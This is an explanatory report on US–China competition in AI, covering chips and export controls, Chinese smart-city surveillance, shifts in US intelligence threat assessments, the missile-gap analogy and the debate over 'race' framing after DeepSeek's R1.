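# US–China competition in AI, surveillance and smart cities: is it a race?

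## What are the United States and China competing over?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that gets machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as writing a report or recognising a face. Companies in the two countries compete for customers. Both countries' armed forces want the technology, and both governments regard it as a source of national power. American officials often describe this competition as a race that one side must win. China has also installed surveillance cameras throughout its cities, often as part of "smart city" projects, and Chinese companies sell similar systems abroad. In the American debate, people cite these systems as evidence of what China can do with AI and as a warning of what would follow if China won.

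Political speeches make the object of the competition sound clearer than it is. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast episode from the Washington think tank, opens with clips of two American cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States leads in AI, with China well behind, and wants to keep that lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Bessent could almost be describing commercial competition, while Burgum uses a military term. The wording matters because, as the episode's host, Ryan Hass, points out, the Trump administration uses racing language to explain its drive to produce more energy and to limit regulation of AI companies.

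### Models, compute and chips

An AI model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is now far behind it.

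Several American companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official now at MIT, doubts that AGI's arrival will be clearly announced, and told Brookings that one can argue a form of it exists already. "Superintelligence" usually means more capable AI that exceeds human abilities, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The president's reason, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, is that "artificial" means fake.

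Training and running these models takes compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, cites estimates that American companies will together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Edelman adds that the industry now measures a data centre by the electricity it draws rather than the number of chips it holds.

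An AI chip does the calculations that AI needs very quickly and efficiently, in exchange for doing other calculations worse, according to the working definition in *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, first designed for computer graphics. Hanna Dohmen, also of CSET, has said that no completely agreed definition exists. That matters when governments write rules about AI chips, as Washington does in restricting which ones China may buy. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier product of the American chip designer Nvidia, remained the best that Chinese customers could get with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

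Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers and get answers on the developer's terms. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, release open-weight models. Edelman reports that some American firms privately admit to using Chinese models, despite their unease, because they cost about 5% as much as the American alternatives.

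A developer can also borrow from a closed model through distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs to transfer some of its abilities. Both practices matter when describing the competition as a race, because they let whoever is behind close part of the gap for much less than the leader paid.

### Smart cities and safe cities

"Smart city" is a much looser term than any of these. It usually means a city that manages its services with data from networked sensors, cameras and records. For instance, traffic lights respond to congestion, or a dispatcher can see which ambulance is nearest. The *Draft international guidelines on people-centred smart cities* (2025), from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, set a higher standard: residents should take part in the design, the city should protect their rights, and technology should remain a means to an end. Actual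 projects can fall far short of either description. The Thai technology expert Somkiat Tangkitvanich told Steven Feldstein, who compiled an index of AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, that Phuket's smart city turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

A safe city is a smart-city package of cameras, a command centre and analysis software that vendors sell mainly for policing. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei sells packages under this name. *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”*, a brief by Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts Huawei's agreements. It includes agreements for face and number-plate recognition, crowd monitoring, the detection of abandoned objects and the monitoring of social media. It leaves out public Wi-Fi, traffic congestion, energy use and online government services, unless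 a customer bought these together with one of the security functions.

The line between surveillance and ordinary city management is hard to draw in China. According to Ekman's *China's Smart Cities* (2019), the government first spoke of "safe cities" and only later of "smart cities" or "smart-safe cities". Its definition still stresses security in a broad sense, from fires and traffic accidents to terrorism and "social stability". In January 2019, Chinese state media counted more than 500 smart-city pilots, finished or under construction. Other Chinese data put the number that existed in 2018 closer to 400, and Ekman considers all of these figures difficult to verify. Even with a correct total, we would not know how many of the cities run serious surveillance and how many mostly manage traffic. American official descriptions tend to put both in one sentence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security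 Review Commission's *China's Smart Cities Development*, for example, lists the control of traffic, energy use and crime, then adds that the data also serve "to augment state power".

### Why one kind of software turns up everywhere

Software that recognises faces, vehicles and events in video has uses in commerce, city management, policing and the military. To recognise faces, one program usually marks out each face in a frame, and a second turns it into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The system then compares this list with those on file and raises an alert if two are close enough. Number plates are easier, since the software only has to read them. For events, developers train the software on examples of what the customer wants to detect, such as a crowd forming or a car going the wrong way.

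None of these steps depends on who the customer is. Researchers at CSET note that surveillance algorithms often have harmless commercial uses, such as tagging people in social media photos. They also sorted English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 by task. Work relevant to surveillance made up less than 10% of the total, and about 6% in China in both 2015 and 2019. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve almost any application. A count of papers in one language cannot show what anyone deployed, but it suggests that most of the progress useful to a police camera comes from research with no particular connection to policing.

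Some AI products, and the companies that make them, cross the lines between civilian, police and military use. Ekman describes a Chinese company, Number 1 Community, whose face recognition gets residents through the gates of their housing compound faster and also sends their photos to the police. Norinco, a Chinese arms maker, sells a "Safe and Smart City" package. Feldstein describes towers that the American defence company Anduril makes for the Mexican border, which scan a two-mile radius and use AI to tell people from wildlife. A government that restricts a rival's military or police technology therefore also restricts products that civilians buy. A government that subsidises civilian AI may help its police and army, whether it means to or not.

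Most video analysis software performs only a few recognition tasks and runs on modest hardware, while general-purpose frontier models take vastly more compute to train. A country could be very good at one and mediocre at the other, so widespread use of smart cameras is weak evidence about which country has the best general models.

### Four descriptions of the contest

Politicians and journalists describe the competition in at least four ways, sometimes switching between them within one speech. More than one description could be true, but each requires different evidence.

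The mildest possibility is economic competition. Companies and countries compete for sales, investment and productivity, and both countries can get richer at the same time. This description is right only if the main stakes are commercial and profit-seeking firms make most of the important decisions. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) proposes measuring the competition by company revenue, market share and national income. The description fits best if AI is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, is useful across the whole economy and brings benefits as it spreads. In that case, diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people, matters more than having the most capable model in a laboratory. Chan thinks Chinese policy is already based on this assumption. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that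 it wants AI in factories, hospitals and schools but mostly does not organise itself around building AGI.

Race framing describes the contest as one in which two sides pursue the same goal and arriving first decides the outcome. For that to fit, the two countries would need a shared goal, which Chan's contrast puts in some doubt, and the benefit of getting there first would have to last. Such a benefit is called a first-mover advantage. It goes to whoever develops or deploys a technology first, perhaps because customers get used to one product or because early profits pay for the next version. In the most dramatic version of the argument, the first country to reach AGI or superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Being first is worth much less if the runner-up can get nearly the same thing six months later by distillation.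 Edelman has heard estimates of the American lead that range from three months to eighteen, and whether either is alarming depends on what a lead of that length would secure.

In an arms race, two rivals build up weapons in response to each other, usually faster than they otherwise would. The classic cause is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Lewis's examples are the battleships of the late nineteenth century and the nuclear missiles of the 1950s and 1960s, which governments could count. For the term to apply to AI, the two states would have to be building weapons, or something that works like a weapon, and each would have to be speeding up because the other is. Lewis objects that AI is a software tool, and that dozens of private companies are building it for profit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*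 (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that scholars have mostly settled on a narrower usage. They tend to call the competition over AI as a whole a "technology race", while accepting that it could include an arms race in military applications.

Rivals in an arms race sometimes agree on limits. The nearest equivalent for AI is pacing, or limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safeguards can keep up. Trump ruled this out for the United States in September 2026, telling reporters the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

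"New Cold War" is the broadest of the four, because it covers the whole relationship between the two countries. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications to see what the phrase adds to "race" or "competition". The phrase presents AI as a matter of national security that calls for exceptional measures, uses military imagery, and invites comparison with the American struggle against the Soviet Union. People who accept the comparison point to an ideological divide, emerging coalitions and rivalry for influence in poorer countries. Surveillance is most directly relevant here, because some of them expect AI to shape the competition between democracies and authoritarian governments.

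The Cold War description holds only if other countries sort themselves into something like two camps and the American and Chinese technology industries separate. Feldstein found that in Saudi Arabia, Huawei was helping to build safe cities, Google was setting up cloud servers and the British arms maker BAE was selling mass surveillance systems, which does not look much like a bloc. Beijing officially rejects talk of a new Cold War as a smear by "some political forces in the US", though it also accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality" for trying to cut Chinese firms off from technology.

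### The main players

On the American side, the intelligence community, a group of government agencies, produces the Annual Threat Assessment, a public report to Congress on threats to the country. Congress passes laws and holds hearings. Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) is his testimony to an April 2026 House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The White House negotiates with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and directs export controls, which the Commerce Department writes and enforces. The frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private companies that compete with one another at least as hard as with anyone in China.

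China's State Council, the national cabinet, issues the plans that ministries and provinces carry out. Local governments build the smart cities, but from a list that the central housing ministry drew up in 2013, whereas in France, Ekman notes, mayors have taken the initiative. China's best-known model developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the subject of Chan's *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

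The surveillance vendors are mostly different companies. Huawei and ZTE sell telecommunications networks and the city platforms that run on them, Hikvision and Dahua make cameras, and SenseTime develops face recognition and other vision software. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein singled out Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE among Chinese suppliers of AI surveillance worldwide.

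### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- December 2017: The US National Security Strategy names China a "strategic competitor", language that He and Heeks say both American parties took up.
- October 2019: The US Commerce Department puts Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.
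- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- 16 November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi approve a trade truce, and Washington pauses the expansion of its export control list, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).
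- September 2026: At a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, CBS News reports.
- 19 November 2026: Three days after Washington tightens its chip restrictions again, Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

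## What do US security assessments say about China?

The Annual Threat Assessment, which the US intelligence agencies present to Congress, is the closest thing to an official American view of Chinese AI. In the 2024 and 2025 assessments, the agencies said that Chinese companies lead the world in surveillance technology, right after a sentence about China's use of AI in smart cities. They left out both claims in 2026.

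The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, to publish the assessment. ODNI's National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, prepares the text with the agencies. It is short, deals mostly with the coming year, and keeps most of its sources secret. Because it is a list of threats, it does not give a balanced account of a rival's strengths and weaknesses. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2021) states that it leaves out adversaries' vulnerabilities. The 2024 and 2025 editions included a passage on China's difficulties, such as corruption, demographics and the economy, but the passage did not cover AI.

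### How the wording changed

CSET's *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2019 annual threat assessment on "the global race to develop artificial intelligence", which the agencies expected to speed up the development of AI systems built for particular applications. China was not yet the main subject of the assessment. Overt Defense's *US Intelligence Community Releases Annual Threat Assessment* (2021) notes that the 2019 edition covered "China and Russia" in about two-thirds of a page among the regional threats, while the 2021 edition began with three pages on China alone.

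In 2021 the agencies named AI as one of several technologies that Beijing considered critical, and reported that China wanted to lead in various emerging fields by 2030. They covered surveillance separately, under cyber threats, and wrote that China "leads the world in applying surveillance systems and censorship", particularly against minorities such as the Uyghurs.

That line stayed in for four editions but became shorter. The naval scholar Andrew Erickson reposts the China passages, which makes the edits easy to follow. Erickson's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) refers to "minorities" instead of the Uyghurs, and its China chapter does not mention AI. Erickson's *ODNI's "Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community"* (2023) drops the reference to minorities as well. It mentions AI in one sentence, in a passage on influence operations,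 stating that China is quickly improving its AI and data analysis and could use them beyond its borders.

The sentence about smart cities had appeared by 2024. The disruptive technology chapter of ODNI's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* lists what China wants AI for, from healthcare and drug discovery to smart cities, the mass surveillance of its people and "intelligent weapons platforms". It describes Chinese AI firms as "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. The older line about applying surveillance still appears 19 pages earlier in the assessment.

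ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) moved this material into the China chapter, replaced drug discovery with science and technology in general, and kept the claim about world leaders. The agencies added a judgement that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also added that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "probably" plan to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for purposes such as fake news and impersonation. The China chapter no longer includes the line about China leading the world in applying surveillance.

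ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and reports that it aims to become the global AI leader by 2030. The assessment stresses that China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, and attributes this to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It adds that staying in the lead gives the United States a "first-mover advantage". The AI section does not list uses of AI or mention world-leading surveillance firms.

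The 34-page document does not mention smart cities or Chinese mass surveillance. Its overview of China mentions AI once, as an area in which Beijing wants to depend less on the United States.

In 2021 the agencies presented surveillance as something the Chinese state did to its own people. By 2025 they presented it mainly as a sign of technological strength, and in 2026 they presented it as neither. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the agencies increasingly describe AI in strategic as well as technical terms, and that the 2026 report omits disinformation, which had been one of the main worries about AI in 2024.

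ODNI gave no reason for the cuts. Its analysts may have changed their minds about Chinese surveillance firms, but the cuts may also reflect changes in the report's structure or in politics. The 2026 edition groups most of its material by type of threat instead of by country, so the old China technology chapter no longer exists. The White House had put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and after the trade truce that October the agencies described Beijing as wanting a "productive, stable economic relationship". The cuts do not show that ODNI has retracted its earlier assessment, and the 2026 text is not evidence that Chinese surveillance technology has fallen behind.

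### What "almost certainly" means

American analysts give words of probability fixed meanings. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, explained why in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65 per cent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

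ICD 203, a 2015 directive on analytic standards, now sets the probability range for each term. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99. Confidence levels are separate from these ranges. "Low confidence" describes the quality of the sources and reasoning, which can be poor even when the event looks likely. The 2025 and 2026 reports give no confidence level for any of their statements on Chinese AI.

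In the 2025 paragraph, "almost certainly" applies only to the existence of a strategy. The agencies gave no odds of its success, which makes the paragraph less alarming than it first looks. They could also easily be near-certain that the strategy existed, since the State Council's 2017 plan had made the 2030 goal public. "Displace the United States" is their interpretation of the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation, and a fair one, because only one country can be the main centre. CNAS (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports the general point about intent. It concluded that Xi and other Chinese leaders see leadership in AI as critical to military and economic power. It also warned that much American commentary on Chinese AI was far from the facts.

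The judgement about the PLA is much weaker. "Probably" leaves a chance of between one in five and almost one in two that the PLA has no such plan. The judgement also covers only what the PLA intends to do with language models, not whether the models would work.

The sentences about capability sound firmer than the rest because most of them have no hedge. "World leaders" in video analytics could mean the largest sales, the most accurate software or the most cameras installed. The agencies do not say which they mean, and they name no company, test or market share. The older claim, that China "leads the world in applying surveillance", is about how much the Chinese state uses the technology, and a country could lead in use even if its software were mediocre.

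The agencies can be more specific when they have something to count. In 2024 they projected that China would make 40 per cent of the world's older-generation chips by 2025, "judging from the number of new factories" due to open. The following year they put its share of world capacity at 39.3 per cent. Output and capacity are not quite the same measure, but the projection looks accurate, and the agencies had stated its basis. The paragraphs on Chinese AI contain nothing that readers can check in this way.

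ODNI's sentence about first-mover advantage concerns the United States, while the agencies' expertise is in foreign countries. It also assumes the point in dispute. Whoever leads has moved first, more or less by definition, but people disagree about whether the lead brings a lasting benefit, and ODNI gives no argument either way.

In the same section, the agencies write that America's leading position in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". If that is right, part of the Chinese effort is a response to American success, which is how rivals in an arms race behave. In their chapter on space, the agencies warn that stronger American satellite networks will pose a "security dilemma" to competitors and probably push them towards new weapons, but they do not use that phrase about AI.

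### Is the 2026 assessment too mild?

Some critics think the agencies now understate the threat. An article in The National Interest (2026), which the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies also carries on its site, praises the report's general treatment of cyber threats. But it criticizes the report's hedging on the most important points, including specific cyber operations already under way and the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis.

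The assessments support the complaint about cyber operations. In 2025 the agencies named Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to set up access to American infrastructure for use in a crisis, and Salt Typhoon, which compromised American telecommunications networks. In 2026 they still called China the most active and persistent cyber threat, but named neither campaign. They also dropped the 2025 statement that China presents "the most comprehensive and robust military threat" to the United States.

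The critics' charge is harder to judge on Taiwan. The 2026 assessment states that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. This judgement is reassuring, but it is also clear enough that events could prove it wrong, which is not true of most of the AI section. The critics' examples are about hacking and Taiwan. The article approves of the decision to cover AI, so it gives little support to the idea that the agencies are hiding a Chinese lead in the field.

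After the 2025 US security assessment came out, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said that Washington had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

### Two commissions that went further

The intelligence agencies are not supposed to recommend policy, but Congress has other bodies that do. Two of those bodies have made much bolder statements about AI than the agencies have.

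Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as a temporary body. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if current trends do not change. They already considered China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and called its domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values liberty. Their recommendations included raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

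The commissioners drew heavily on public material, such as Chinese plans and figures on research and talent, which is decent evidence of China's ambition and growing capacity. Their forecast, however, depends on "current trends" continuing and has no probability attached, so an analyst working under ICD 203 would have had to rewrite it. Several commissioners also worked for companies that stood to gain from federal spending on AI. That is a reason to look for independent support for their conclusions, though it does not make them wrong, and it would have been odd to write such a report without people from the industry.

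Congress set up the permanent U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. The leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. The first of its November 2024 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in defence supply chains.

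The US and China are in a race to AGI only if China is also trying to build it. The commission's report had a chapter on Chinese work in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, but it did not document a Chinese state programme to build AGI, as the journalist Garrison Lovely objected within days. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and argued from history that countries which exploit new technology first can shift the balance of power. That historical argument is reasonable, but it does not show what China was doing in 2024. Chan's description of China as not "AGI-pilled" suggests that it was not racing towards AGI.

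The commissioners may have known more than they published. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2022 Executive Summary* (2022), members that year visited two American military commands, took briefings from foreign officials and outside experts, and could put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But a public recommendation on this scale needs a public justification, and the published report did not give one. Even Schmidt opposed the idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rivals to sabotage it or start their own.

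### The missile gap

American estimates of a rival's technology have been badly wrong before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Over the following year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have about 100 such missiles by around 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The United States had no plans to match that in time. Politicians called the difference the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

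US analysts lowered their estimate of the Soviet intercontinental missile force each time they revised it. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In June 1961 they estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers, and in September they lowered that to 10 to 25. Historians now usually put the number of operational launchers at the time at four or a few more, which was fewer than the United States had.

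Analysts had been right that the missile, the R-7, existed and flew, but they had very little evidence on production. They worked out what Soviet factories could build if Moscow made the missile a high priority, and people tended to forget that condition. The R-7 was an awful weapon that needed a huge launch site and many hours of preparation, and Soviet leaders decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that factories were turning out rockets like sausages, which suited American alarmists well. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights over it stopped, so until then any missiles the planes failed to find could always be somewhere else. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, consistently produced the highest estimates.

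Most of the evidence that corrected the error came from satellites. By the summer of 1961 the Corona programme had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to rule out large missile forces at most of the suspected sites.

Some of this reasoning resembles the missile gap estimates of the late 1950s. Going from "China has a plan to lead by 2030, and the resources to try" to "China will lead unless we act" again confuses what a rival could do with what it is doing. The Chinese government announces ambitious targets, and Chinese vendors advertise their smart cities, just as Khrushchev advertised rockets. American companies and agencies that want money or lighter regulation have a reason to take these boasts at face value. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project inferred a race mostly from China's general capacity, much as the estimators of 1958 did with the Soviet Union.

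However, outsiders can test China's leading open-weight models against American ones, which Americans could not do with the Soviet R-7 missile in 1959. A large error about the quality of commercial models should therefore not last for years. The missile gap is also a poor guide to whether the next error will overestimate or underestimate China. Investors startled by DeepSeek's R1 had assumed that China was further behind than it was. In the mid-1960s the same intelligence agencies, having learned to be careful, repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

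AI leadership also has no single measure like the launcher count, which settled the earlier argument by finding four launchers where hundreds had been forecast. Leadership could mean having the best model, the most users, the most compute or the most factories running on AI, and the two countries may rank differently on each. Defenders of an inflated claim could therefore respond to any contrary evidence by switching to another measure.

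The comparison with the missile gap is closest on questions that outsiders cannot test, such as what the PLA does with language models, how good Chinese companies' unreleased models are, and whether anyone in Beijing has quietly decided to build AGI. On those questions the public, much like newspaper readers in 1959, may have only the agencies' judgments of what is probable.

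## Where did the idea of an AI race with China come from?

The American idea of an AI race with China dates mostly from July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Chinese leaders had already been alarmed in March 2016, when a program from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Most people in China had thought the board game too complex for a machine. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, calls the match China's "Sputnik moment" in The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* Allison takes the story from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who says Xi Jinping reacted by setting targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

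### From a Chinese plan to an American alarm

American defence and technology circles noticed the plan at once. Transformer's history of the framing, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. The article described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", one at least as important as the space race. Also in 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

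The idea soon spread to the press. According to He and Heeks, the phrase "AI cold war" comes from an October 2018 article in Wired, whose writers thought the American media had been full of talk of a new AI arms race by that summer. Mark Zuckerberg made a commercial version of the argument in the Senate the same year, after a political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg warned that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government.

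Allison's 2019 essay, developed with an unnamed technology executive, described China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in applying AI, on course to overtake the United States within a decade. Allison was already famous for the "Thucydides trap", the theory that a rising power and the dominant one are likely to end up at war.

Much of the evidence came from consumer products and surveillance. Tencent's WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States, a gap that probably owes more to Americans' preference for credit cards than to any weakness in AI. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international face recognition contest, and Allison thought Americans had more or less conceded that field out of concern for privacy. He also warned that AI might let the Communist Party govern well enough to offer other countries a rival to democracy.

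Allison called the AI competition with China a race that the United States "can and must win", but he also worried about an unconstrained arms race and about machines far more intelligent than people. He thought the winner would be the country that made the best use of AI in business and security. The commission that Eric Schmidt chaired took a similar view in 2021.

### Chips, and who gets to AGI first

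American restrictions first targeted particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended them to computing hardware, and it added more rules in 2023 and 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the key work to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) at Oxford.

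Transformer attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. But the first controls came out a month before ChatGPT, which Transformer itself says is what got key members of the administration worried about AGI. The belief therefore better explains why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them.

Three ideas became popular in Washington after that: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If all three are true, delaying China by even a few months could settle the outcome. China could not make the best chips, so restricting its access to them was the obvious way to delay it. Nvidia's lost sales would be trivial compared with what was at stake. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the resulting strategy as maximum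 acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips to Beijing.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) gives the best-known description of the mood among Biden's senior officials. It reports that they worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said in private that they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The quoted words are Axios's paraphrase of background conversations, and they do not mention AGI. They are good evidence that officials were preoccupied with China, but weaker evidence that officials had a particular finish line in mind.

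Two essays from 2024 described what winning the race would mean. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, keep key chips from its rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy.

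### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in American stock market history. Specialists had been following DeepSeek for some time, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that its success was unexpected in the broader American debate.

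Almost everyone found support in R1 for what they already wanted. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Amodei argued for keeping advanced chips from China so that the United States and its allies might stay alone at the frontier. A Chinese engineer replied, in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, that progress in AI rests on open papers, shared code and common engineering practice, which nobody can take back. That is a good argument against trying to keep methods secret, but it does not really answer Amodei, because published methods do not give China the chips he wanted to restrict.

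*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how four groups talked about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1: the American government, Chinese state media, Reddit users, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed to sell in China under US export rules.

- American officials treated the chip as a chokepoint that leaked. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.
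- Xinhua, the state news agency, treated it as a blockade that had failed, and argued that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate.
- On Reddit the chip was mostly a matter of Nvidia's share price.
- Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

Liu and Widder think that talk of a race and decisions about hardware reinforce each other. Washington restricts chip exports, Nvidia makes a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory does well with it, and officials cite the result as a reason for more restrictions. They also found that although R1 had needed far less compute than people expected of a competitive model, American officials concluded that the country had to build data centres faster.

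The comparison is good evidence that one event could support opposite conclusions, and that ordinary enthusiasts cared about more than national pride. But it covers one company over a few months, and people who discuss AI on Reddit or Zhihu are not typical Americans or Chinese. Liu and Widder also conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", which a study of commentary alone cannot establish. Two governments can be competing over a chip even if people interpret it in four different ways, and whether chips leaked through Singapore is a factual question.

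### "Winning the Race"

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The second, which TRT World's *Dominance to dependence* also quotes, says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The administration proposed removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, and getting federal agencies, especially the Pentagon, to buy more AI.

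Building an ecosystem is a very different goal from reaching AGI. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, data storage and models that other products depend on. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". Phenomenal World (2025) describes the change as a move from guarding America's advantage in chips to exploiting it around the world. It suggests that technology executives were looking for customers abroad after reaching the limits of what they could earn under the export controls.

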